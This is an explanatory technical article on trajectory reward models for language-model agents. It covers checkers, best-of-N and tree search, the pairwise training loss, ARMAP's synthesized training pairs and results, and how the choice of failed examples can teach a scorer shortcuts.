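# Trajectory reward models for language-model agents learned from demonstrations

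## What is a trajectory reward model, and why learn one from demonstrations?

A trajectory reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an instruction and the record of an attempt to carry it out, and scores whether the attempt succeeded. The attempts come from language-model agents, systems in which a large language model browses websites, operates software or calls tools for a user. A program can check the result for some tasks, but no such program exists for many others, and a learned score is one way to judge attempts at those.

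Online shopping makes a convenient example. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store from 1.18 million products that they scraped from Amazon. One of their instructions asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Suppose the shopper also wears a size 9. A successful attempt could look like this (the page types and the form of the actions are WebShop's, the run itself is invented):

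| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search page with an empty search bar | search[waterproof sneakers black and blue] |
| 2 | Results page with a list of products | choose[title of the second product] |
| 3 | Item page: 79 dollars, buttons for color and size | choose[Desc] |
| 4 | Item-detail page: waterproof upper, cushioned sole | choose[Previous] |
| 5 | Item page again | choose[Black and blue] |
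| 6 | Item page, color selected | choose[Size 9] |
| 7 | Item page, color and size selected | choose[Buy] |

An observation is what the agent receives from its environment at each step, here the text of a page or, often, a screenshot. An action is what the agent does next. The policy is the model that chooses the actions. It assigns a probability to every possible action given the history so far, which is why two attempts at the same task can differ. The trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt, including any reasoning the agent wrote down.

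*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses R(x, h) for the score that the reward model gives a trajectory h of observations and actions as an attempt at instruction x. The same seven steps should score high for the sneaker instruction and low for an instruction to buy sandals. Some reward models return a number on a continuous scale, while others, such as the one in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), return only 1 for success or 0 for failure.

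The trajectory records what appeared on the screen, but not everything that happened. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, distinguishes the observation from the underlying state, which includes files, databases and application memory that the agent may never see. A reward model has to infer success from what was visible.

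### Why checkers are scarce

WebShop does have a checker, a program that determines whether the task was done. It compares the purchased product with the instruction:

reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + 1 if the price is low enough) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker instruction includes two attributes (waterproof and soft sole) and two options, including size, so the denominator is 5. A pair that meets every requirement except the soft sole earns a reward of 0.8. Only a reward of 1 counts as success.

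This works because Yao and colleagues built the store. They compiled a pool of 670 product attributes, hid them from the agent, and had crowd workers write each of the 12,087 instructions for a particular product. A real shop doesn't give outside programs hidden data like this to check against. WebShop can also use one formula because every task in it is a purchase. On more varied benchmarks, experts design rules for each task separately. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as slow, and the rules can still miss a valid solution. In one of its examples, the agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the answer was marked wrong because the rule accepted only the park's name.

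Stored trajectories are even harder to check, because a checker for a desktop task typically inspects the machine after the agent has finished, and that machine is no longer available for a record from last year. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why hand-written checkers cannot keep up with the data that developers now collect, and adds that many real tasks have no outcome a program could check. People can read the records instead, but this takes time. *OSReward* puts the human labor behind its 1,019 labeled trajectories at roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes each, counting three independent annotators and the reviews that followed.

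### What the score is for

The simplest use of a trajectory reward model is to choose among attempts. In best-of-N, the policy makes N independent attempts at the task, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. It suits a simulated store better than a real one, because in a real store the rejected attempts may also have bought sneakers.

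A second use is filtering training data. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,920 WebShop tasks and kept only the 497 trajectories with a full score for training. Those scores came from WebShop's own checker, but a reward model can score trajectories for tasks that have no checker. *OS-Genesis* (2024) has the general-purpose model GPT-4o grade each trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence. It uses the grades to guide sampling instead of discarding every incomplete attempt, on the grounds that these attempts still contain useful exploration.

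The third use is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. The policy attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and an update to the policy makes the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less so. Repeated over many tasks, this pushes up the average score. The quantity to maximize usually has the form

average of R(x, h) over the policy's own attempts − β × (distance from a reference policy)

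where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters more when the reward is learned. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, keeps each new policy close to the previous one because the reward model learned from the previous one's attempts, and may be wrong about behavior it has never seen.

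The score can come from a program or a model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) trains a computer-use agent using an executable function that checks the final state of the environment. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) instead uses a prompted judge, a general model that is instructed to assess the trajectory but not trained to do so. The judge receives the last five screenshots, and its yes-or-no answer is the reward.

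All of these are outcome rewards, which give one score to the whole trajectory. Hu and colleagues note that an attempt may take 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end, which doesn't show which steps deserved it. Qwen-CUA's training gives everything the model generated in an attempt the same credit or blame, so it penalizes a sensible search query in a failed run as much as the wrong purchase that followed.

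A process reward scores each step, either by whether the step is correct or by the final reward expected after it. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, uses the first definition and has the models mark each step as correct or incorrect, as well as judge the whole trajectory. Choudhury uses the second, defining the process reward as the final reward that the policy can expect if it takes this action now and then continues as usual. He estimates it by averaging the results of all recorded attempts that passed through the same point. The two definitions can disagree. For example, opening the page of a 120-dollar pair of sneakers is a wrong step under the first, but it barely lowers the expected reward under the second, since the agent can go back. Step labels can also come from a judgment of the whole trajectory. *SEAgent* (2025) locates the first error in a failed run and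 treats the steps before it as good and the error itself as bad.

### Measuring the scorer

Once a threshold turns the score into a verdict, a reward model can err by rejecting a success or by accepting a failure. The second error is a false success. Four measures keep the two apart:

- Success recall is the share of true successes that the model accepts.
- Failure recall is the share of true failures that it rejects.
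- Balanced accuracy is the average of those two recalls.
- Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that are true successes.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. Sun and colleagues built a difficult test set in which about 70% of the trajectories are failures. A model that rejected every trajectory would get about 70% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

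Precision depends on how good the policy is, as well as on the reward model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, and a reward model correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It accepts 180 successes and 80 failures, so its precision is 69%. If the task is harder and only 50 attempts succeeded, the same model accepts 45 successes and 95 failures. Precision falls to 32%, and about two-thirds of the "successful" training data would be failures. This is why Lù and colleagues make precision their main measure for data filtering. Low success recall mostly wastes good trajectories. Judged against their experts' verdicts, the benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a success recall of 55.9%, which makes them fairly safe for filtering but poor for estimating how often agents succeed.

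### What demonstrations can and cannot settle

A demonstration is a trajectory, produced by a person or a capable agent, that is assumed to accomplish its task. Yao and colleagues collected over 1,600 demonstrations from human shoppers. Demonstrations are attractive because nobody has to write down what success means to produce one.

The direct way to use demonstrations is imitation, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. But a small mistake can take the agent to a page that no demonstrator visited, where further mistakes are more likely. Hu and colleagues cite the standard result that, with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the worst-case total error can grow as H²ε rather than Hε. Imitation also produces only a policy, so it provides no score for choosing among attempts or filtering them.

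Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. The inverse problem starts with the behavior and looks for a reward under which that behavior comes out best. Choudhury writes it as a game between a reward r and a policy π:

min over π, max over r: E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

Here s is the history so far, a is the next action, r(s, a) is the reward for that single step, and E is an average over the expert's steps or the policy's. The reward player chooses r to make the expert's average reward exceed the policy's by as much as possible. The policy player then changes its behavior to reduce that gap, and the two alternate.

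Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. If r is the same constant c for every step, the expert's and the policy's average rewards both equal c. Their difference is then zero for every policy, so the expert is optimal, but tied with an agent that clicks at random. The reward player will move away from the constant once it finds a reward that separates the expert from the policy, but several rewards may do this. Suppose that every demonstration is a tidy purchase of the right sneakers. A reward for buying a product that fits the instruction explains these demonstrations, but so does a reward for pressing Buy once a color and a size are selected, or one for typing queries the way the demonstrators do. These rewards would score a tidy purchase of the wrong sneakers differently, but no demonstration contains one.

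Extra assumptions narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learn a reward from demonstrations alone, though for language models that give single answers, not for agents. They look for the reward whose best policy, under a penalty for straying from a reference model, makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. A constant reward now has the reference model itself as its best policy, so it fits only if that model already reproduces the demonstrations. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. Adding to r any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves that policy unchanged, so the demonstrations still don't determine a unique reward. This doesn't affect the ranking of attempts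 at the same instruction, but it is a real problem for anyone who wants one threshold that separates success from failure across all instructions.

Most developers therefore add failed trajectories and a label source, which determines what counts as success. A reward model can inherit the label source's mistakes.

| Label source | What makes a trajectory a success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An expert produced it | InversePRM, by Choudhury: the policy's own attempts serve as the contrast |
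| Relabeled trajectories | A model rewrote the instruction to fit what the agent did | ARMAP, by Chen and colleagues |
| Prompted judges | Several strong judges agree that it succeeded | OS-Shepherd, by Sun and colleagues |
| Human annotators | Experts reviewed it | AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues, whose labels serve to test judges, not to train them |
| Automatic checker | The environment's own program returned a reward | AgentPRM, by Choudhury |

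Papers use the name "trajectory reward model" regardless of where the labels come from. OS-Genesis uses it for a prompted GPT-4o judge. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) uses it for a model trained without labels of task success, which ranks plans by their similarity to an annotated sequence of skills. A plan that scores high under that model may still fail at the task.

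### Is judging easier than doing?

The approach assumes that a model can recognize success on tasks it could not reliably complete. Chen and colleagues say that evaluation is easier than generation in most agent applications, and they cite two classic works of computational complexity theory, by Richard Karp and Moni Naor. For many combinatorial problems, we can check a proposed solution quickly but know of no quick way to find one. The sneaker task is somewhat similar. The agent must invent a query, pick from a long list of products and back out of dead ends, whereas a judge only has to compare the finished purchase with the instruction.

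The analogy is loose, however. A checker for a combinatorial problem applies an exact rule to a complete solution. A reward model has only a partial record, an instruction in ordinary language, and often the agent's own account of how well it did. If the task was to change a setting and the last screenshot doesn't show whether the change was saved, judging the result may be harder than doing the task.

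Chen and colleagues ran a small test on ScienceWorld, a text environment of elementary science experiments. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model once as a policy and once as a reward model. The trained policy scored 18.6, while the reward model raised a different policy's score from 9.6 to 20.0 with best-of-N and to 28.3 with a tree search. That favors the premise, but the comparison was uneven because the guided system used a second model and could explore up to ten trajectories. Even so, its lead with best-of-N was only 1.4 points. Later work tests judging directly by comparing models' verdicts with those of human experts, and both Lù and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that the models accepted failed runs too often.

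## How is a reward model trained from successes and made-up failures?

Chen and colleagues trained ARMAP's reward models without human labels or a checker. A general language model proposed the tasks, attempted them and produced the failures. For most of this they used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, because commercial models cost more and change too often for others to reproduce the results.

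### From exploration to training pairs

The pipeline has five steps:

1. The language model sees an observation from the environment and a few example tasks, and proposes an instruction.
2. An agent that runs on the language model tries to carry out the instruction, which produces a trajectory.
3. The agent often does something other than what the instruction asked. The language model therefore summarizes the trajectory and rewrites the instruction to fit it. This is hindsight relabeling, and the trajectory now counts as a success.
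4. The language model alters some of the actions to produce a second trajectory, which should fail the rewritten instruction.
5. A smaller model learns to score the success above the failure.

The reward model for WebShop learned from 2,436 such pairs and the one for ScienceWorld from 4,064. The model for Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach 24, learned from 37,885. A WebShop pair took about 2,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and required no human annotation.

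One WebShop instruction asks for two long-lasting Bluetooth speaker units with 4-ohm impedance and 6 watts of power, for less than 50 dollars. In the successful trajectory, the agent buys a 4-ohm, 6-watt pair for 28.36 dollars. In the failed one, it buys a 4-ohm, 20-watt pair for 42.66 dollars. The second pair has the right impedance and is within the budget, and the agent claims in its written reasoning that the product meets every requirement. To tell the two trajectories apart, a reward model has to compare the wattage with the instruction.

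The printed ScienceWorld pair is much cruder. The instruction is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse, then move it to a green box in the kitchen. In the failed trajectory, the agent reaches the greenhouse, connects a painting to the kitchen, and then tries to connect itself to a bathtub. The successful trajectory is also flawed, because it ends when the agent focuses on the jug, before the jug reaches the green box. Chen and colleagues may have shortened the example for print. But no person or program verifies either trajectory, so the pipeline would not catch such an error. The ScienceWorld prompt for rewriting instructions presents the existing description as a correct account of the trajectory and calls only for more detail.

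The prompts also contain example tasks that follow ScienceWorld's wording, including details such as the colored boxes, so the reward model trains on tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

### The pairwise loss

ARMAP's reward model starts from VILA, an open model with 3 billion parameters that reads text and images. VILA normally produces text, so Chen and colleagues added a layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score R(x, h).

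The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i ÷ (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e to the power of a score, this probability becomes σ(R_i − R_j), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The loss for a successful trajectory h+ and a failed one h− is then

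loss = −log σ(R(x, h+) − R(x, h−))

Suppose the 6-watt purchase scores 1.2 and the 20-watt purchase scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that the 6-watt purchase is better is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of successes above those of their paired failures.

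A pair contributes less to training the better the model already separates it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the gradient has a weight of 1 − σ(difference). This weight is 0.31 for the speakers, but only 0.018, about one-seventeenth as much, when the difference is 4. The pair with the painting and the bathtub probably reaches that difference early in training and contributes almost nothing afterwards.

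The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. As with rewards learned from demonstrations alone, adding the same amount to all of an instruction's scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training doesn't establish whether a response is good in absolute terms. Suppose the right and wrong speakers score 1.2 and 0.4, while the right and wrong sneakers score −3.0 and −3.8. Both pairs have a loss of 0.37, but any threshold low enough to accept the right sneakers also accepts the wrong speakers.

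A developer who wants a verdict of success or failure therefore has to calibrate the threshold separately, by scoring trajectories with known outcomes across many instructions and choosing the threshold that gives the required precision or recall. Even then, a single threshold works only to the extent that scores happen to be comparable across instructions.

### Comparisons or labels of 0 and 1?

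A simpler option is to train the model without pairs, to predict 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on ScienceWorld and reported the results in an appendix. The pairwise version did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered four policies, two ways of using the score and two test sets.

The difference was largest when the reward model chose among attempts by the Llama 70B policy. The pairwise version scored 57.3 and 57.0 on the two test sets. The version trained on labels of 0 and 1 scored 47.2 and 43.3, lower than the 53.9 and 50.6 for a single random attempt by the same policy.

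Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that comparisons capture finer preferences. Pairing may also help because both trajectories answer the same instruction, so any effect of the instruction that shifts both scores equally cancels out. A model that predicts 0 or 1 has to find one boundary that works for every instruction, which is harder and isn't needed for choosing among attempts at the same task.

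The pairwise model produces a graded score, but it doesn't learn from graded labels. The 20-watt speakers count as a failure just as much as the attempt to connect the agent to a bathtub, although WebShop's checker would give the speakers partial credit. Chen and colleagues did not test graded labels, but Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use them in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They train a model to predict the total reward still to come at a given step, by minimizing the squared error against the reward the agent went on to receive. The labels come from the environment's own reward, so this version can't be trained where no checker exists.

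### Searching with the score

Chen and colleagues combined the reward model with three ways of searching for a good trajectory without retraining the policy. The simplest, best-of-N, only requires ranking the attempts.

In Reflexion, the agent attempts a task repeatedly, and after each attempt it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and keeps it in memory for the next try. ARMAP stops at the first attempt whose reward score is above a threshold and returns that attempt. If none of ten attempts scores above the threshold, it returns the last one on WebShop and Game of 24, and the first one on ScienceWorld. This stopping rule depends on the absolute score, which the pairwise loss doesn't determine. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task and policy, and don't explain how they chose the values.

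Monte Carlo tree search explores variations of earlier attempts instead of starting afresh each time. Each node of the tree is a state of the environment, and each branch is an action. For example, the agent might search for "waterproof sneakers", open the third product and buy it. If the reward model scores this trajectory 0.4, the algorithm records 0.4 as the value of each action in it, unless an earlier trajectory through that action scored higher. On the next attempt, the search favors actions with high recorded values and actions it has rarely tried, so it might repeat the query but open a different product. At each state, ARMAP considers only the ten actions that the policy rates highest.

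Tree search can recover from a poor start. In one WebShop example, the results page contains no suitable product, and the search goes back to try another query. But this only works if the environment can return to an earlier state. Tree search also relies on the reward model throughout, so a high score for a wrong purchase can draw the remaining attempts toward similar purchases.

Hwang and colleagues use a different search. They run several trajectories side by side and, at certain steps, drop the less promising ones and duplicate the more promising ones. Each trajectory has a weight, which changes at every step:

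w_t = w_(t−1) × exp(V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)) + r(s_(t−1)) ÷ β)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, V estimates the reward from that point onward, r is the reward at a single step, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy. A trajectory gains weight when its expected reward rises. With enough trajectories and an accurate V, the result approaches the ideal result of reinforcement learning with that penalty, though the agent never changes. In tests on WebShop, ScienceWorld and a crafting game, Hwang and colleagues' method did better than prompting alone. With more computation at test time, it also beat a reinforcement-learning baseline.

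Search also lets a user change the goal without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues subtracted the product's price from the reward score on WebShop. With tree search, the average price fell from 97.9 to 69.0 dollars, while the benchmark score fell from 66.8 to 62.4. Subtracting the number of actions instead shortened the average trajectory from 4.5 to 4.0 actions and lowered the benchmark score by 1.3 points. The published formula has no weight to balance the reward score against the price. As written, it would let a one-dollar price difference outweigh the 0.8 points between the two pairs of speakers.

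### Results on the three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested four open-weight policies, and the table shows the largest, Llama 70B, and the smallest, Phi 3.8B. "Sampling" is one random attempt, and "greedy" is one attempt in which the policy always produces its most probable output. The other methods could use up to 10 trajectories on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 on Game of 24.

| Policy | Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | Game of 24 |
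|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Sampling | 52.0 | 53.9 | 50.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama 70B | Greedy | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama 70B | Reflexion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 70B | Best-of-N | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 70B | Tree search | 66.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 24.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | Sampling | 34.7 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | Greedy | 42.4 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 3.8B | Reflexion | 53.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
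| Phi 3.8B | Best-of-N | 52.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | Tree search | 53.7 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 |

The WebShop figures are average rewards from the checker, multiplied by 100. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this from the success rate, which is the share of instructions that earn the full reward. A score of 66.8 therefore doesn't mean that the agent bought the right product two-thirds of the time, and a score can rise because imperfect purchases match more of the instruction. When Yao and colleagues rescored samples of human shopping trajectories by hand, the checker agreed fairly well with human judgment but was somewhat too strict, because its exact matching misses synonyms.

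WebShop provides the clearest evidence that the reward model helps. All three search methods beat both baselines for all four policies. Tree search's gain over greedy ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 8B to 21.0 points for Mistral 7B.

The results for the 70B policy on ScienceWorld are much weaker. Best-of-N beats sampling by 3.4 points on the seen set and 6.4 on the unseen set, so the reward model chooses better than chance. But best-of-N beats a single greedy attempt by only 0.1 points on the seen set and 1.9 on the unseen set, with up to ten times as many attempts. Tree search beats the greedy attempt by 1.0 and 0.8 points, and Reflexion beats it by 1.8 and 1.6.

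Gains this small may be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues don't report error bars. They based their ScienceWorld environment on an earlier setup, for which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) lists 194 seen and 211 unseen test tasks. On 194 tasks, a gain of 0.1 points in the average equals about a fifth of the full score on one task. If individual task scores have a standard deviation of 40 points out of 100, which is a rough guess, the standard error of the average is about 3 points.

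The ARMAP paper describes its method as consistently better than both baselines, but with Phi 3.8B, the Reflexion variant scores slightly below sampling on both ScienceWorld sets. The paper suggests that Reflexion may need a policy that can learn from its mistakes. It also concludes that weaker policies benefit more on average, which is true of Phi and Mistral when the baseline is sampling. Against greedy decoding, however, the average gain from tree search is 12.5 points for Phi, 11.8 for Llama 70B and only 3.7 for Llama 8B, so there is no clear relationship with the policy's strength.

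On Game of 24, best-of-N doubles the 70B policy's success rate from 9.6% to 19%, which is still low for a method with up to 100 attempts per puzzle. If every attempt had a 9.6% chance of being correct, almost all puzzles would have at least one correct solution among 100 attempts. Puzzles differ in difficulty, so the real share of puzzles with a correct solution is lower. Chen and colleagues don't report that share, so readers can't tell how often the reward model failed to select a correct solution that was available. A short program could find every correct attempt, since checking one takes only arithmetic.

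The appendix also reports results on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home. With a reward model trained on about 1,600 synthesized pairs, best-of-N sampling raised success over greedy decoding from 18% to 30% on one test set and from 30% to 45% on the other. With GPT-4o, a much stronger policy, and five attempts per task, success rose from 82% to 84% and from 90% to 95%.

### What the ablations isolate

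On ScienceWorld, Chen and colleagues report a score of 18.6 for VILA fine-tuned as a policy and 28.3 for Phi 3.8B with reward-guided tree search. The two systems differ in policy model and number of attempts as well as method, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. A fairer test would give the fine-tuned VILA policy ten attempts too and let the reward model guide its search.

A second ablation replaces the trained reward model with a prompted judge and keeps the policy and the search fixed. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, is about 20 times larger than VILA.

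| Scorer for Phi 3.8B on ScienceWorld, seen | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted 70B judge | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Trained 3B reward model | 20.0 | 28.3 |

The small trained model scores higher in both comparisons and costs much less to run, but with tree search it leads by only 1.8 points. A single random attempt by Phi scores 10.0. Tree search adds 16.5 points to that with the prompted judge and 18.3 with the trained model, so most of the improvement came from searching with a usable score rather than from training the scorer.

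The judge may also have been at a disadvantage because it had two worked examples in its prompt, while the reward model had trained on thousands of pairs. The examples also encourage generous grading. In one, the agent focuses on a glass cup but fails to move it into the purple box, and the sample answer scores this attempt 0.75 out of 1. If the judge often gives such round numbers, several attempts will tie, and best-of-N can't choose between them.

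In another ablation, Chen and colleagues had different models generate the training pairs. The Llama 8B policy's best-of-N score on the seen set ranged from 32.2 to 35.7, against 29.9 for greedy. Llama 70B's data gave the highest score, and Phi 3.8B's came second with 34.7, even though Phi rarely completes ScienceWorld tasks itself. This makes sense if relabeling works, because the agent that explores doesn't have to achieve the goal it was given. But the differences between generators are again only a few points and may be noise.

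The amount of data and the choice of base model matter more. Chen and colleagues say that the method works well even with a fraction of the training data. That holds for Phi, where 1/25 of the data still gives a better result than sampling. For the 70B policy, it doesn't:

| How the 70B policy's attempt was chosen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| At random (sampling) | 53.9 | 50.6 |
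| VILA 3B, all data | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| VILA 3B, 1/5 of the data | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| VILA 3B, 1/25 of the data | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| VILA 13B, all data | 61.2 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA 13B, all data | 44.3 | 48.2 |

Trained on about 800 pairs instead of 4,064, the reward model selects slightly worse attempts than a random draw. LLaVA 13B, an older image-and-text model, does even worse on the seen set despite its size. A weak reward model can therefore help a weak policy but harm a strong one, probably because a weak policy makes many crude mistakes that even a poor scorer can recognize, while a strong policy's failures look more like successes. VILA 13B, however, lifts the 70B policy 4.0 points above greedy on the seen set and 5.6 on the unseen set, the only gains for this policy on ScienceWorld that look larger than noise.

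Chen and colleagues also removed the screenshots from the WebShop reward model's input. The 70B policy's best-of-N score fell by 0.4 points and Mistral 7B's by 3.1, so most of the information is in the pages' text.

All these figures measure the reward model indirectly, through the scores of the policies it guides. They don't include its success recall or failure recall, which could be poor even where search improves.

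### Where the reward model goes wrong

According to Chen and colleagues, the reward model's most common error is to miss one of several requirements in an instruction. In their example, it favors a product with the right price and size but misses a requirement about fluoride, which only the product description mentions. If the agent never opens the description, the trajectory contains no evidence about fluoride, so part of the problem may be missing information and not the reward model.

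In another example, the agent should have chosen both a color and a size for a blackout shade. The reward model prioritized the color. Chen and colleagues count this as a mistake because size generally matters more than color in everyday life. But WebShop's formula treats all options equally, so the checker would penalize the mistake no more than a wrong color.

In the ScienceWorld example, the agent has to find the animals with the longest and shortest life spans, but the reward model could not rank a dragonfly and a chipmunk by life span. Even a complete trajectory may not contain this fact, which has to come from what VILA learned before.

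Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have a prompted language model with broader knowledge adjust the scores. The other is to build training pairs around more complex and detailed requirements. A reward model is unlikely to learn that fluoride matters unless some of its training failures differ from their successes in a detail like that.

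## What does the choice of failures teach the reward model?

A reward model learns to recognize whatever separates the successes from the failures in its training data. That may be the outcome of the task, but it may also be the length of a run, its wording or the way it ends. A short derivation makes this precise for the pairwise loss.

### What the best possible scorer measures

Fix an instruction x. Suppose that training draws each success from a distribution p+(h|x) and each failure, independently, from a distribution p−(h|x). Now take two trajectories, g and h, that appear together as a pair. Either g is the success, with a probability proportional to p+(g|x) × p−(h|x), or h is, with a probability proportional to p+(h|x) × p−(g|x). So the probability that g is the success is

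p+(g|x) p−(h|x) ÷ [p+(g|x) p−(h|x) + p+(h|x) p−(g|x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p+(g|x) p−(h|x) turns this into

σ( log [p+(g|x) ÷ p−(g|x)] − log [p+(h|x) ÷ p−(h|x)] )

The reward model predicts σ(R(x, g) − R(x, h)) for the same pair. Its average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability for every pair, which requires

R(x, h) = log [p+(h|x) ÷ p−(h|x)] + c(x)

As before, the constant c(x) can differ between instructions. Training on labels of 0 and 1 gives the same ratio, but the proportion of successes to failures for each instruction then fixes the constant. The result assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, and it does not determine the score of trajectories that appear in neither set.

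The score does measure task success in one important case, when both sets are attempts by the same policy, correctly sorted into successes and failures. Bayes' rule then gives p+(h|x) = p(h|x) × P(success|x, h) ÷ P(success|x), and the failures have a matching formula. The policy's probability p(h|x) cancels in the ratio, so the score equals the log odds that the trajectory succeeded, plus a constant for a given x.

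Synthesized failures break this cancellation because a different process produced them. Suppose that the agent buys the right sneakers in 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Suppose also that 99% of the successes and 1% of the failures contain reasoning in the original agent's wording, and that wording and purchase are independent within each set. The purchase then raises or lowers the score by log 9 = 2.2, and the wording by log 99 = 4.6. A trajectory with the wrong sneakers and the original agent's wording therefore scores 2.4, while one with the right sneakers and different wording scores −2.4.

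### Why edited copies change the result

ARMAP doesn't draw its failures independently, since each one is a success with altered actions. Let k(h|g) be the probability that editing g produces h. The log odds that g is the success in the pair are now

log [p+(g|x) ÷ p+(h|x)] + log [k(h|g) ÷ k(g|h)]

The term containing k depends on how easily an edit turns one trajectory into the other, and a model that scores each trajectory separately usually cannot reproduce it exactly. Training finds the best approximation, which is no longer the density ratio.

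This has a large practical advantage because the original and the copy share the query, most of the pages and much of the wording, so the reward model can only use the edit to tell them apart. The model may learn that the wattage is wrong, but it may also learn to spot traces of the editing, such as reasoning that no longer fits the action after it.

The disadvantage is that the loss never compares a success with an edited copy of a different success, whereas best-of-N has to rank independent attempts that took different routes. When each instruction comes with only one pair, the model also can't estimate the distribution of successes or failures for that instruction. It has to rely on differences that recur across thousands of instructions, and an artifact of the editing process recurs more reliably than any particular mistake about a product.

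### A shortcut in the shoe shop

Take the seven-step sneaker purchase from the beginning, and suppose that every failure is a successful run cut short. One of them stops after step 5, with the color selected but no size, and the agent never presses Buy. Consider a scorer with only two features:

R = u × (the last action is Buy) + v × (the product fits the instruction)

Both features equal 1 in the successful run. In the cut run, the Buy feature is 0, but the other feature is still 1 because the right product is on the screen. The two scores therefore differ by u, the loss is −log σ(u), and training raises u without changing v. If v starts at 0, it is still 0 when u reaches 4 and the loss has fallen to 0.018. A run that buys leaky sneakers then scores 4, the same as one that buys the right pair.

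We now add a failed run in which the agent opens a pair of sneakers that isn't waterproof, selects the color and size, and presses Buy. This run and the successful one both earn u, so their scores differ by v. The loss on this comparison starts at 0.69, and its gradient has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.018 for the cut run, so training now changes almost only v. Once v also reaches 4, buying the right sneakers scores 8, while the wrong purchase and the unfinished purchase each score 4.

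A real model has many more features and starts with some knowledge of shoes, so it won't necessarily rely on the shortcut alone. But using only cut runs as failures doesn't train it to use that knowledge. If the failures were all wrong purchases instead, every training run would end with Buy, and the model would never learn to give unfinished runs a low score.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the *UI-Genie* reward model for phone agents on several kinds of corrupted trajectories. They cut successful trajectories short, replace segments with actions from other tasks in the same app, and append unnecessary steps after the task is complete. No single rule about how a trajectory ends separates all of these from the successes. They also collect hard negatives, which are incorrect actions that an early version of the reward model accepted.

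### What each kind of failure can teach

| Kind of failure | What a model can learn from it | Gap or likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Altered actions, run in the environment | Whether details match the instruction | Traces of the edit; mistakes nobody thought to inject |
| Written by a language model without execution | The same details, at lower cost | Invented pages that differ from real ones |
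| Another task's instruction | Whether the run belongs to the instruction | Matching the topic is often enough |
| Random walk | Whether the agent acts with a purpose | Contains few near misses |
| Run cut short | Whether the agent finished | Any neat ending looks good |
| Real failed attempt | Mistakes that agents make | Length and repetition; requires a label source |

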